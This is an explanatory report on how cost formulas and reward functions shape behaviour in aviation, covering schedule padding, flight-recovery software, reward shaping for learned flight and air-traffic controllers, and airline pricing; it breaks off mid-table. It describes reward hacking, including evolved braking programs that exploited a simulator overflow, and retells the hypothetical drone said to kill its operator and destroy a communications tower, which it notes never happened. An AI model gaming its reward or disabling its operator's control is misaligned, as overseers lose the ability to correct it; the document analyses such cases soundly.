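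Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem (2018), in *Where did the time go?*, modelled this as a balance between two costs. Let c_late be what the airline loses for each minute that a flight exceeds its published duration, and c_early what it loses for each minute by which the flight is shorter. Let F(t) be the share of flights that take no longer than t minutes. Adding a minute to the published duration saves c_late on the flights that would have exceeded it and adds c_early on the rest. The two balance when

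F(t) = c_late ÷ (c_late + c_early).

If a late minute costs three times as much as an early one, the airline should publish a duration that 75% of its flights can meet. If the ranking makes a late minute cost nine times as much as an early one, the figure rises to 90%, and the published duration grows although the flights have not changed.

The study applied the model to 43 million US domestic flights, on routes that the same airlines served throughout 1997 to 2017. Published flight durations rose by 8.1%. More than 45% of the increase came from airlines aiming for a higher chance of arriving on time, and a similar share came from more time on the ground. Time in the air hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues inferred the airlines' motives from their schedules, so this breakdown depends on the model being right.

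More direct evidence comes from three airlines that had to start reporting later than the others. Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019), in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets*, found that these airlines lengthened their schedules by an average of 1.4 minutes. Competitors on the same routes added about 2.3 minutes, while actual flight times stayed the same. Because many flights arrive close to the on-time limit, these small changes improved punctuality scores by 15% for the airlines that had already been reporting.

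The benefit of a better ranking did not initially outweigh the cost of longer schedules. *Why Do Airlines Systematically Schedule Their Flights to Arrive Late?* examined nearly 67 million flights from 1988 to 2000 and found that airlines scheduled flights for well under their expected travel time. Forbes, Yuan and Lederman (2018), in *Do Airlines Pad Their Schedules?*, found that schedules in 2016 were about eight minutes longer than in 1990 for the same airline, route and month. Recorded delays fell over that period even though flights took longer.

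Padding gives passengers a more realistic arrival time, but Yimga and Gorjidooz (2019), in *Airline schedule padding and consumer choice behavior*, associated it with an overall loss to consumers. Padding can also hide worsening service. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics doctoral student at Harvard, which found that delays of three hours or more were four times as common as 30 years earlier.

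### Cancellations after the tarmac delay rule

In April 2010, the US government made airlines liable for fines of up to $27,500 per passenger if they kept people on the tarmac aboard a domestic flight for more than three hours. The rule followed several notorious delays, including one in February 2007 when a storm trapped some passengers in New York for as long as seven hours. An airline can avoid the fine by taking off sooner, returning to the gate or cancelling the flight.

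Yan, Vaze and colleagues report in *Tarmac Delay Policies* that an average of 1,408 flights a year waited three hours or more before take-off from 2006 to 2008, but only about six a year did from 2011 to 2013.

Fukui and Nagata (2014), in *Flight cancellation as a reaction to the tarmac delay rule*, looked for a side effect of the rule in data on individual airlines from May 2008 to April 2012. They found that airlines became more cautious after the government investigated them for possible violations, cancelling more flights and holding more at the gate. The effect lasted at least two years. They estimated that pre-emptive cancellations affected about 308,900 passengers in 2011. That is a small fraction of US air travel, which Yan and colleagues estimated at about 487 million domestic passengers in 2007.

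Other studies agree that cancellations rose but differ on how long the effect lasted. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that flights were more likely to be cancelled in the summer of 2010 than a year earlier, after allowing for weather and congestion. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Effects of the Tarmac Delay Rule on Flight Cancellations and Delays* (2016) used data up to the end of 2014 and found an increase only in the first three years. On the 10% of airline routes where two-hour waits had been most common, the rule caused about seven extra cancellations a day. At about 100 passengers a flight, that would affect roughly 250,000 people a year, similar in scale to Fukui and Nagata's figure.

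The audit found no obvious link between the rule and gate delays, whereas Fukui and Nagata had found an increase. Its analysis of delays did not adjust for other causes, so it is weak evidence against their finding. *Flight Cancellation as a Reaction to the Tarmac Delay Rule* (Fukui, 2025) still uses the data from 2008 to 2012, so it can't show how airlines have responded since the government issued a new version of the rule in 2021.

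Yan and colleagues simulated cancelling every 2007 flight that had waited at least three hours on the tarmac and rebooking its passengers on flights with free seats. The average delay for those passengers rose from 283 minutes to 617. Each minute saved on the tarmac added about three minutes to passengers' total delay, although the ratio ranged from 1.7 to 11 depending on when the aircraft would have returned to the gate.

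Cancellations after 5 pm did the most harm because few flights remained that day. The simulation exaggerated the difference between these and earlier cancellations by allowing a maximum delay of 16 hours for people disrupted in the evening and eight hours for others, but a smaller difference remained when the maximum was the same for everyone. A limit of three and a half hours only for flights due to leave before 5 pm would have added about half a minute of delay for each minute saved.

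The rule targeted time on the tarmac, which passengers hate. A minute in a locked aircraft may be worse than a minute in a hotel, so an increase in total delay doesn't prove that the rule was a mistake. But the increase does show that time on the tarmac is a poor proxy for the total harm a disruption causes.

### How recovery software scores a plan

Recovery software makes the same choice between delaying and cancelling, but for hundreds of flights at once. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues, 2025) describes AIRS, a system from the Polish company Quantumz.io. AIRS first repairs aircraft and crew schedules, then finds seats for passengers.

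In the first stage, the software lists options for each affected flight, such as leaving an hour late with a different crew, or not flying at all. Every option has a cost, and the solver picks exactly one for each flight so as to minimise

delay costs + cancellation costs + missed-maintenance costs + unused-slot costs.

A slot is permission to use a busy airport at a particular time. An airline that leaves a slot unused too often may lose it, so its staff can add an artificial penalty to make the software protect that slot.

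Crew flying limits and airport capacity are hard constraints. The designers wanted to forbid missed maintenance too, but a ban might leave no possible plan on a very bad day, so they gave it a high penalty instead. The airline also sets a maximum delay. If this is three hours, the software can't choose a four-hour delay, however much harm cancelling the flight would do.

The first stage does not directly account for passengers' itineraries. The second stage keeps passengers on their original flights where it can and finds the earliest available alternative for the rest. It then tries small changes to the schedule and keeps those that lower the total cost, which now includes disrupted journeys. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the problem may disrupt passengers more than necessary, but solving it all at once would take far more time and memory.

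Their tests give some idea of how much the first stage can miss. In five simulated disruptions, each with 608 flights and 85 aircraft, about four minutes of second-stage changes lowered the total cost by 12% to 52%. Some of that reduction may come simply from the extra searching.

### A four-hour delay or a night at the airport

In this invented example, the last flight of the day is scheduled to leave at 21:00 with 120 passengers. Its aircraft is late, so the flight cannot leave before 01:00. The crew can legally wait. If the airline cancels, all the passengers can take a flight at 08:00 the next morning, and a spare aircraft at the destination covers the late aircraft's next flight.

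The software assigns a cost of €100 to each minute of delay and a fixed €15,000 to each cancellation. The airline calculated the fixed figure by averaging the cost of past cancellations, most of which happened during the day, when passengers could travel a few hours later.

| | Leave at 01:00 | Cancel and rebook |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers' delay | 4 hours | 11 hours |
| Delay cost (240 minutes × €100) | €24,000 | €0 |
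| Fixed cancellation cost | €0 | €15,000 |
| **Total in the original formula** | **€24,000** | **€15,000** |
| Overnight cost (120 passengers × €150) | €0 | €18,000 |
| **Total in the corrected formula** | **€24,000** | **€33,000** |

Under the original formula, cancelling is €9,000 cheaper, so the software cancels the flight. The formula does not distinguish this flight from one at 14:00 whose passengers could leave at 16:00.

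Now the airline adds €150 for each passenger stranded overnight, to cover a hotel, meals and some of the inconvenience. Cancelling becomes €9,000 more expensive than the delay, so the software holds the flight until 01:00. Cancelling was originally €9,000 cheaper, so with 120 passengers the two options cost the same when the added charge is €75 each. If the airline counted only a hotel room costing less than €75 per passenger, the software would still cancel the flight.

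Average cancellation costs are simple to use and can be accurate for a year's budget, but they can still be wrong for a particular flight, such as the last one of the day. AirInsight's *Updating airline cancellation costs and customer disruption* (2014) describes a cost model that used averages across groups of aircraft and was meant to give only a rough order of magnitude. The model counted each cancellation as affecting two flights, since an aircraft that stays where it is can't operate its next one. It was meant as a starting point, to which each airline would add its own costs and customer service standards.

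Software can cancel the last flight after a chain of delays because it has searched too few alternatives, even when its formula is sound. In a small demonstration of AIRS, the first round of calculation considered only a few alternatives and usually cancelled that flight. The second round added more options and found a plan with no cancellations.

### Why an efficient timetable spreads delays

The timetable determines how much recovery work there will be. Slack, the spare time between flights, costs money every day because aircraft and crews could be flying, but it helps only when something goes wrong. If planners optimise a timetable for a day on which every flight runs as planned, the formula includes the cost of slack but none of its benefit, so the optimiser removes the slack.

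Suppose an aircraft makes four flights a day and needs at least 40 minutes on the ground between them. One timetable allows exactly 40 minutes and another allows 55. The first flight arrives 45 minutes late.

| | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 | Flight 4 | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes on the ground | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 180 minutes |
| 55 minutes on the ground | 45 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 90 minutes |

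The slack uses 45 minutes of aircraft time every day and saves 90 minutes of delay on a bad day. If one day in five is bad, it saves an average of 18 minutes a day. The slack is then worth having if a minute of delay costs more than two and a half times as much as a minute of idle aircraft time. But when planners test both timetables only on a normal day, neither has any delay, and the tighter one scores better however much they value punctuality. To compare the timetables fairly, they have to score each one over many possible days, including bad ones.

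The location of the spare time matters too. *Airline Mitigation of Propagated Delays* (2019) analysed a model with two consecutive flights. The best schedule used only spare time on the ground and in the second flight to stop a delay from spreading. Extra time in the first flight was unnecessary for this purpose, because time on the ground had the same effect without distorting the schedule. Padding that an airline adds to improve its ranking may therefore be in the wrong place to protect later flights.

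When Continental introduced its bonuses, it also lengthened the time between flights and replaced or moved the senior manager at every airport. Its overall punctuality improved, but the bonuses may explain only part of the improvement. A 2026 analysis by AirInsight suggests that early delays matter so much because an airline that has lost control of its schedule, typically by 1 pm, doesn't make up the lost time until operations reset overnight.

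### Southwest's collapse in December 2022

A severe winter storm in late December 2022 started a disruption in which Southwest Airlines cancelled about 16,700 flights and stranded around two million passengers. The testimony to Congress describes a cause of the collapse other than a bad cost formula in a recovery tool.

*Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray* (Murray, 2023) gives the pilots' union's account of how two programs at Southwest could produce conflicting plans. Baker rerouted aircraft and passengers, while SkySolver reassigned crews. The plans could conflict because Baker did not properly account for where crews were or whether they could fly.

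Late cancellations then arrived faster than staff could process them, and schedulers had to redo the plans they had already prepared for the next day. The airline lost track of some crew members, who spent hours on the telephone trying to report where they were. By 26 December, staff were matching crews to aircraft with pencil and paper, and Southwest decided to cut its flights by more than half for several days. It operated 517 flights without passengers to put aircraft and crews back in position.

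Murray also blamed poor preparation for the storm and years of neglect by managers. The union was in dispute with those managers, but the airline's leaders described the technical problem in similar terms. Andrew Watterson, the chief operating officer, said that aircraft were available but the technology could not match crews with them. Bob Jordan, the chief executive, denied that technology had caused the collapse, but said the software had been solving problems that were already in the past.

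Overload and bad data caused most of this failure. A different penalty for cancellations would not have helped Southwest locate its crews. According to the union, other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, which also suggests that the fault lay in how Southwest used it. Baker's neglect of crews is closer to a reward fault, because a plan could score well in Baker with no crew to fly it, and a faster computer would not have changed that. But Baker lacked a constraint on which crews were available, and changing the penalty weights could not have replaced it.

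### Recovery tools in 2026 and who decides

Airlines still make many recovery decisions by hand. Staff in an operations control centre commonly deal with aircraft first, then crews and finally passengers, often under severe time pressure. Rodrigues and colleagues say airlines make limited use of advanced recovery software. Airlines' computer systems are often incompatible, recovery plans for large disruptions take too long to calculate, and controllers need to understand a plan before they approve it.

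AIRS is one of the newer tools that companies offer. Its developers present it as support for the control centre, which sends it the current schedule and known disruptions and receives a repaired schedule. The centre's staff then issue the instructions. In tests, a full calculation took a little over nine minutes on an ordinary high-end processor.

The developers claim that recovery with AIRS costs less than manual recovery or methods that handle each resource in turn. Their published results compare its final plans only with its own earlier ones, so they don't show how much better it is than an experienced controller. The tests also used the developers' own cost formula.

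In the invented example, a controller who saw only total costs would find cancellation €9,000 cheaper. With a few minutes to choose among plans for 600 flights, the controller could easily accept the cancellation. If the screen also showed that the plan would leave 120 people at the airport overnight, the controller would have a reason to question it.

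## Reward shaping for learned flight and traffic controllers

Recovery software calculates a new plan each time something goes wrong, whereas reinforcement learning does most of the computation beforehand. Engineers train a policy in a simulator, and the finished controller only has to apply it. They rarely get the reward function right the first time, so they watch what the policy does, add or change a term, and train again.

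Some added reward terms, such as a bonus for approaching a runway, only help the agent find a good policy sooner. Others are meant to change which policy is best, because they cover something the designers care about but had left out.

### Recovering a jet trainer from an upset

An upset is an unintended departure from normal flight, such as a nose more than 25 degrees above the horizon or a bank of more than 45 degrees. Some military aircraft have a recovery system that returns them to level flight when the pilot activates it. Engineers normally write its control rules by hand. In *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Demir, Cilan and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a recovery system in simulation for the Hürjet, a jet trainer built by their employer, Turkish Aerospace.

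The agent moves the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and the elevator, which pitches its nose up or down. Its target is a roll angle of zero (wings level) and a flight path angle of zero (neither climbing nor descending). For each angle, the reward is

1 − e ÷ (1 + e), where e = |target − actual| ÷ scale.

This gives 1 at the target, 0.5 when the error equals the scale, and almost nothing for a large error. In the final version, the total for each step was

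0.25 × roll reward + 0.75 × flight path reward − 0.1 × aileron change − 0.1 × elevator change.

The last two terms measure how fast the agent changes its commands, as a fraction of the maximum. The scales were 0.157 for roll and 4.5 for flight path. The paper doesn't give their units, but 0.157 radians is 9 degrees, and 4.5 would make sense in degrees.

Demir and colleagues reached this formula in stages. The first version rewarded only the two angles, with equal weights. After some time the agent's commands began to oscillate. The reward did not penalize moving the controls back and forth, so training did not discourage it.

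The second version added the penalties for changing the commands, which made the flying smoother. When the penalties were too large, however, the agent did nothing. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose a recovery takes ten steps, during which both commands change at half the maximum rate. The agent earns nothing until the aircraft is level and 1 point a step afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value used in the study, level flight is worth about 3.5 points at the start of the recovery. If each command change has a weight of 0.1, the discounted penalties total about 0.65 points, so recovering is worthwhile. At a weight of 0.6 they total 3.9 points, and the best policy is to leave the controls alone and stay in the upset.

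In the third version, the reward for one angle depended on progress with the other. Demir and colleagues multiplied the rewards together and tried both orders, roll first and flight path first. Neither order produced an acceptable policy, even after they searched for better training settings, possibly because a product stays close to zero until both factors are large, so an untrained agent gets almost no credit for improving only one angle.

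### Flying inverted to protect the pilot

The earlier agents often exposed the pilot to negative g, the force that lifts a person out of the seat. Demir and colleagues regard anything below −2 g as potentially lethal, so in the fourth version they ended the training run whenever the force went below that.

Ending a run early penalises an agent only if it would otherwise have earned more reward. Here, steady level flight earns 1 point a step, so an agent that exceeds the −2 g limit loses all the points it could have earned later. If the designers had expressed the same goals as penalties, with zero for perfect flight, ending the run early would have stopped the penalties, and the agent might have learned to exceed the limit on purpose.

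The new limit changed how the agent recovered from a steep climb. An upright aircraft has to push its nose down to level off, which causes negative g. An inverted aircraft can pull its nose towards the horizon, which presses the pilot into the seat. The agent learned to keep the aircraft between 90 and 270 degrees of roll until its flight path was level, then roll it upright. When the aircraft started with its nose down, where negative g doesn't help, the agent recovered much as before.

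The agent also loses little reward for this manoeuvre under the final weights. If the roll scale is 9 degrees, the roll reward is 0.09 at a bank of 90 degrees and 0.05 when the aircraft is inverted. The weight of 0.25 reduces that difference to about 0.01 points a step. An inverted aircraft on a level flight path earns 0.76 points a step, while an upright one still climbing at 45 degrees earns 0.32. The agent therefore gains far more by correcting the flight path first.

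The paper is unclear about whether the final reward also kept an explicit order. It describes the fourth version's roll reward as dependent on the flight path, but its results section rejects ordered rewards and recommends the second version with the g limit added.

The inverted flight achieved what the designers wanted, a quick return to level flight without dangerous forces on the pilot. Someone who saw only the roll angle might mistake it for reward hacking, because the aircraft spends several seconds far from the wings-level attitude it is rewarded for. Behaviour that the designers didn't predict is a reason to examine the policy, but it doesn't make the policy wrong.

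### How well the recovery system performed

Demir and colleagues published results for two starting positions, both in a climb. The times are approximate.

| Starting position | Result | Conventional controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100° bank, 45° climb | Wings level | 8 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 100° bank, 45° climb | Flight path level | Not fully reached | 8 seconds |
| 30° bank, 60° climb | Wings level | 12 seconds | 8 seconds |
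| 30° bank, 60° climb | Flight path level | Not fully reached | 10 seconds |

In the first case, the conventional controller exposed the pilot to negative g, but the learned controller did not. Negative g also occurred in the second case, though it is unclear from the paper which controller was in use. The −2 g limit applied only during training, so nothing in the finished policy blocks a manoeuvre that exceeds it.

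Experts at the company that developed the learned controller compared it with the conventional one over the whole range of upsets and preferred it, mainly for its speed. The paper gives no failure rate or other overall figures. It also doesn't explain how engineers had tuned the conventional controller, so the comparison may overstate the learned one's advantage.

The reward has no term for lost altitude. A pilot who enters an upset near the ground might prefer a slower recovery that loses less altitude, but the published recovery times don't show how much altitude the policy loses.

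### A penalty for changing speed

Unwanted control movements are also a problem in air traffic control, where each one can require another instruction to a pilot. Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, trained a policy to keep simulated airliners apart on crossing and merging routes. Each aircraft had to stay on its route, but every 12 seconds it could slow to its minimum cruising speed, hold its current speed or accelerate to its maximum.

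The reward depended only on d, the distance to the nearest aircraft in nautical miles:

- −1 if d was less than 3, which counted as a loss of separation
- −0.1 + 0.005d if d was at least 3 but less than 10
- 0 otherwise.

The reward function gives a small penalty when two aircraft are between 3 and 10 miles apart, falling from 0.085 at 3 miles to 0.05 just under 10, to encourage them to move apart before they lose separation. In 200 test runs with 30 aircraft each, an average of 29.99 aircraft crossed the intersections without a conflict, and all 30 passed the merging point without one.

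This reward gave aircraft no incentive to hold their speed. When no other aircraft was within 10 miles, slowing down, holding speed and accelerating all earned zero, so an aircraft could change speed every 12 seconds without penalty. The paper also lists minimising delay as an objective, but the formula has no term for it.

In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020), Brittain, Yang and Wei added a penalty of 0.001 for each speed change because a real system should advise a change only when aircraft might otherwise lose separation. They kept the penalty small so that it would not outweigh safety. Ignoring discounting, a change is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a loss of separation on a single later step by more than roughly 0.1 percentage points, so the penalty mainly discourages changes that barely reduce that risk.

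The new policy held speed much more often than an earlier one without the penalty, and the penalty is the obvious explanation. The new policy also kept aircraft apart at least as well, with averages of 29.99, 30 and 30 conflict-free aircraft out of 30 on three route layouts. The better separation probably came from other changes Brittain and colleagues had made, to the neural network and the training method.

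The constants in a reward function matter as much as its terms. The 2020 paper lists the number that multiplies distance as 0.05, not 0.005. With 0.05, the penalty between 3 and 10 miles becomes a bonus that rises to 0.4 points just under 10 miles, which is 400 times the size of the penalty for a speed change. An aircraft would then earn the most by following another at slightly less than 10 miles. The figure may well be a misprint, but the reported results can't confirm this because both values discourage aircraft from coming within 3 miles of each other.

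### Fewer instructions from the controller

Human air traffic controllers try to give as few instructions as possible, because each one takes radio time and adds work for both pilot and controller. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues built this preference into the reward in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026).

The agent guided two simulated airliners through an artificial sector. Every six seconds it could turn one of them 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The version that also had to keep the aircraft apart used four kinds of reward.

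| Term | Weight | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for distance from the centre of the route | 1.0 | Leaving the route and straying into other airspace |
| Penalty for a recent instruction | 0.3 | Overloading pilots, controllers and the radio frequency |
| Penalty for a close predicted passing distance | 2.0 | Losing separation, now or if the controller gives no further instructions |
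| Bonuses at the end of the run | 1.0 | Missing the exit, leaving the sector or giving 30 or more instructions to an aircraft |

Carvell and colleagues first trained a policy only to follow routes, without the penalty for recent instructions or the bonus for giving few instructions. It averaged 113 instructions in a 30-minute run and kept turning the aircraft left and right to stay on the centre line. The first upset recovery agent had oscillated in much the same way. Both did so because corrections could increase the reward and were not penalised.

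The added penalty equals 1 − n/10, where n is the number of steps since the last instruction, and disappears after ten steps, or one minute. With this penalty at a weight of 0.25 and the bonus restored, the average fell to 14.5 instructions.

The formula penalises time spent soon after an instruction rather than the number of instructions, so the agent gets a smaller total penalty if it gives them in bursts. Suppose it turns an aircraft by 30 degrees in three 10-degree turns, and n is zero on the step when it gives an instruction. A single turn has a total penalty of 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.1 = 5.5 before weighting, so three turns a minute apart have a penalty of 16.5. Three turns on consecutive steps have a penalty of only 1 + 1 + 5.5 = 7.5, because each new instruction restarts the penalty before most of the previous one has built up.

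A pilot expects one instruction to turn 30 degrees and would be annoyed by a burst of smaller turns. Carvell and colleagues had foreseen these bursts and made use of them with a program called online action-stacking. It runs the policy several times before the aircraft moves, adds up repeated turns in the same direction, and sends the total as one instruction. In one case, it combined seven turns of 10 degrees into a single turn of 70. The average number of instructions fell again, to 7.2.

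The designers could instead have let the agent choose turns of up to 90 degrees directly. A policy trained this way averaged 6.3 instructions, not significantly fewer than 7.2, but it had to learn to choose among 37 actions instead of the stacked version's five.

### Safety when the controller stops giving instructions

The distance term in the 2019 and 2020 rewards has no effect until two aircraft are within 10 miles of each other. Human controllers work further ahead. They try to arrange traffic so that it would stay safe even if they gave no more instructions, for example because the radio failed. Carvell and colleagues therefore used the predicted closest distance between the aircraft, p, as well as their current distance, d. Up to 150 nautical miles, the safety term is

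(d/150 − 1) × exp(−(p/5)²).

For two aircraft 75 miles apart on a collision course, this gives −0.5, or −1 after weighting. If they are due to pass 5 miles apart, the minimum allowed, the weighted penalty is 0.37, and at 10 miles it is 0.02. The penalty grows as the aircraft approach each other, so the agent gets more reward by resolving the conflict early.

Adding this goal made it much harder to limit instructions. In 100 test runs, the policy with action-stacking averaged 81.2 instructions and allowed one loss of separation. The policy that chose from 37 actions averaged 126.3 instructions and allowed nine losses. One run shown in the paper needed only seven instructions, which is far from typical.

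An average of 81.2 instructions also means that the policy usually missed the final bonus, which required fewer than 30 instructions for each aircraft, or at most 58 for the pair. This result is consistent with the priorities in the formula, because the safety term had more than six times the weight of the penalty for recent instructions. But one loss of separation in 100 runs with only two aircraft is far too many for real traffic, and the policy needed many instructions even to achieve that.

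### Bonuses that an aircraft can collect only once

Dedicated corridors may one day separate air taxis and drones from other traffic. In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) trained small groups of simulated aircraft to enter, follow and leave a corridor without a central controller.

To guide learning, the reward includes a continuous term for getting closer to the corridor's entrance, and later to its exit, plus a bonus for passing each. The aircraft gets each bonus only once, so it can't collect more by flying back and forth across the entrance. A further penalty discourages it from skipping the corridor or going through the stages in reverse.

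Unlike a potential-based bonus, this bonus does not cancel out over a complete run, so it could change which policy is best. For example, it could make a detour through the corridor worthwhile when a direct route would be better. The designers wanted aircraft to use the corridor, so that effect is welcome.

Aloor and Balakrishnan trained with three aircraft and tested with up to ten. The aircraft stayed inside the corridor boundaries at least 94% of the time. Spacing was harder to maintain, because the reward penalised violations but did not make spacing a hard constraint. With three aircraft, they were closer than the required 300 metres for 1% or 2% of their time in the corridors. With ten, the figure was between 12% and 17%, depending on the layout. They never collided, but a real system would have needed a separate safety mechanism to intervene.

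The printed formula has a sign error. The spacing term grows as aircraft get closer than the desired distance, and the formula adds it to the total, which would reward crowding. The text calls the term a penalty, so the minus sign is probably missing only from the paper. The same error in a program would train aircraft to fly too close together, unless the separate penalty for conflicts outweighed it.

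### Programs that broke a braking simulator

A policy can also get a high score by exploiting an error in the simulator. The best-known aviation case comes from Robert Feldt's work in the late 1990s on systems that stop landing aircraft with a cable. The aircraft's hook catches the cable, which unwinds tape from two drums, and a computer controls how hard the drums are braked.

Feldt used genetic programming to write the braking software. In this method, a computer generates many random programs, scores them, and combines and alters the best ones to make the next generation. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes runs with 1,000 programs over 200 generations. Each program received penalties for stopping too late and for putting too much force on the cable, the hook or the pilot, with zero as a perfect score.

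The scoring included a form of reward shaping. A program that failed to stop the aircraft within 335 metres received 80% of the maximum penalty, plus up to another 20% depending on the aircraft's remaining speed. Programs that nearly stopped the aircraft therefore scored better than those that hardly braked, which guided the search towards programs that could stop it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 experiment in which Feldt evolved programs to brake landing aircraft. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The programs braked so violently that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or pilot, so a landing that would have been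 disastrous in reality received a perfect score.

This is a first-hand account, because Feldt is one of the paper's many authors, though it appeared about 20 years after the event. It places the system on an aircraft carrier, whereas the 1998 paper places it on a runway. The 1998 paper doesn't mention the overflow. The best of its 80 programs failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the worst failed 3,609. Feldt had presumably fixed the simulator by then. The paper does warn that the software used to score the programs must be free of errors, calling it "a single point of failure".

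The same scoring formula would have given these programs a terrible score if the arithmetic had been correct, so the fault was a software bug rather than a flaw in the reward. The search exposed the bug by trying enormous forces and keeping whatever scored well. Ordinary testing might never have revealed it, because a human engineer would have had no reason to command such forces.

Lehman and colleagues collected similar cases from other fields. In one, simulated swimming creatures learned to twitch small body parts very fast, because the simulator's errors added up during rapid motion and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. In another, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and in the longer steps they sank slightly into the ground before the simulator detected the overlap and pushed them out, which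 made them bounce along without effort.

These errors can also be useful. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt's experience led to ideas about using evolution to find software bugs. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) proposed using evolved programs, before engineers commit to a design, to show which requirements are hard to meet and which conflict.

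### The drone that never attacked its operator

A widely repeated story about reward hacking in aviation describes an experiment that never took place. At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Verdict reported him saying that the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes told it not to attack. In the account in Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim*, the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

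Hamilton soon corrected the story, telling Fox News that "we've never run that experiment". The conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, added a correction describing the story as a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*.

Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and the story resembles real cases in which a new penalty closed one loophole and left another open. But a person made up both the reward and the drone's response, so the story is not evidence of how any trained system has behaved.

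## Pricing systems that learn from their own decisions

An airline's pricing software learns from ticket sales that its own earlier decisions helped to produce, whereas learned flight controllers mostly train in a simulator that stays the same whatever the controller does. If the software offered few expensive tickets last month, its records will show few expensive tickets sold, whatever customers would have paid. Recorded sales are therefore a poor proxy for demand, even though the reward function may be right, because the airline wants revenue.

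### How many seats to hold back

Airlines usually sell the same seat at several fares. Cheap tickets tend to sell early and expensive ones late, so an airline that accepts every early booking may have no seat left for a late customer who would pay more. The protection level is the number of seats an airline holds back for the higher fare.

Ken Littlewood of the British Overseas Airways Corporation devised the earliest rule for setting it. Let p_low and p_high be the two fares, x the number of unsold seats, and D the number of high-fare customers still to come. The airline should accept another cheap booking as long as

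p_low ≥ p_high × P(D ≥ x).

The left side is the guaranteed income from selling the seat now. The right side is the average income from keeping it, because the airline will sell it at the high fare only if at least x high-fare customers appear.

Suppose an airline sells seats on a 90-seat aircraft at two fares, €150 and €300. Keeping a seat for a high-fare customer is worthwhile if the chance of selling it at that fare is above 50%, so the airline protects roughly the median number of high-fare customers. If the forecast gives a 51% chance of at least 54 such customers and a 49% chance of at least 55, the airline protects 54 seats and sells 36 at the low fare. If the low fare were €240, the chance would have to be above 80%, so the airline would protect fewer seats.

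The rule assumes that high-fare demand doesn't depend on whether the cheap fare is open. In practice, many people who would pay €300 will buy a €150 ticket if they see one.

### Three rounds of the spiral

*Models of the spiral-down effect in revenue management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses what happens when an airline estimates high-fare demand from past sales and ignores the effect of cheap tickets on those sales. Cheap tickets reduce high-fare sales, so the airline lowers its estimate and reserves fewer seats for high-fare customers. It then sells more cheap tickets, which reduce high-fare sales again.

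In this invented example, 90 customers want each flight, and 60 of them would pay €300 if they had to. The other 30 would pay at most €150. The two groups arrive evenly mixed, and everyone buys the cheap fare while it is open. A round is a month of identical flights. After each round, the airline uses its high-fare sales per flight as the new median for high-fare demand and applies Littlewood's rule.

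| Per flight | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats protected | 54 | 36 | 24 |
| Cheap tickets sold | 36 | 54 | 66 |
| High-fare tickets sold | 36 | 24 | 16 |
| Empty seats | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Revenue | €16,200 | €15,300 | €14,700 |

In the first round, the first 36 customers buy all the cheap tickets, although 24 of them would have paid €300. Of the 54 who arrive later, 36 pay the high fare and 18 leave. The airline had protected 54 seats and sold only 36 of them, so it appears from its records to have protected too many. It protects 36 in the second round, 24 in the third and 16 in the fourth. Revenue falls towards €13,500, the revenue from 90 cheap tickets.

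The number of customers willing to pay €300 never changes. A manager who watched only how full the aircraft were would see an improvement, from 72 passengers to 82. The forecast errors would also shrink, from 18 seats to 8, so the system would appear to be learning well.

The fault here lies in the model of customers, not in the reward function.

### Breaking the loop

One remedy is to record which fares were open at each sale and forecast demand separately for each combination of open fares. The software can then estimate how customers choose among the fares on offer. In the example, two out of three customers who see only the high fare pay €300, an average of €200 per customer, while customers who see both fares pay €150. The airline therefore earns more by keeping the cheap fare closed, which brings in €18,000 a flight.

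Protecting more seats does not always raise revenue. If only one customer in three would pay the high fare, closing the low fare would bring in an average of €100 per customer instead of €150. The faulty system would still protect fewer seats each round, but revenue would rise. A falling protection level is therefore a reason to check the forecast but does not prove that it is wrong.

Airlines can also stop some customers from switching by attaching conditions to cheap tickets, such as booking weeks ahead or staying for a minimum time. These conditions exclude many business travellers, which brings the market closer to the one that Littlewood's rule assumes. They work less well if travellers who would pay more can easily meet them.

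If past sales include no flights on which the cheap fare was closed, the airline has to experiment to find out how many customers would pay €300. Closing the cheap fare on a few flights would reveal the 60 customers willing to pay that much. If there were only 30, each test flight would earn €9,000, which is €4,500 less than the €13,500 from selling every seat cheaply.

### Agents that learn to keep prices high

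When several airlines fly the same route, each one's sales also depend on the others' fares. If every airline uses a learning agent rewarded for that airline's profit, each agent learns partly from the others' behaviour.

Suppose two airlines each charge either €200 or €150, with these invented daily profits:

| | Rival charges €200 | Rival charges €150 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge €200** | €50,000 | €20,000 |
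| **Charge €150** | €60,000 | €35,000 |

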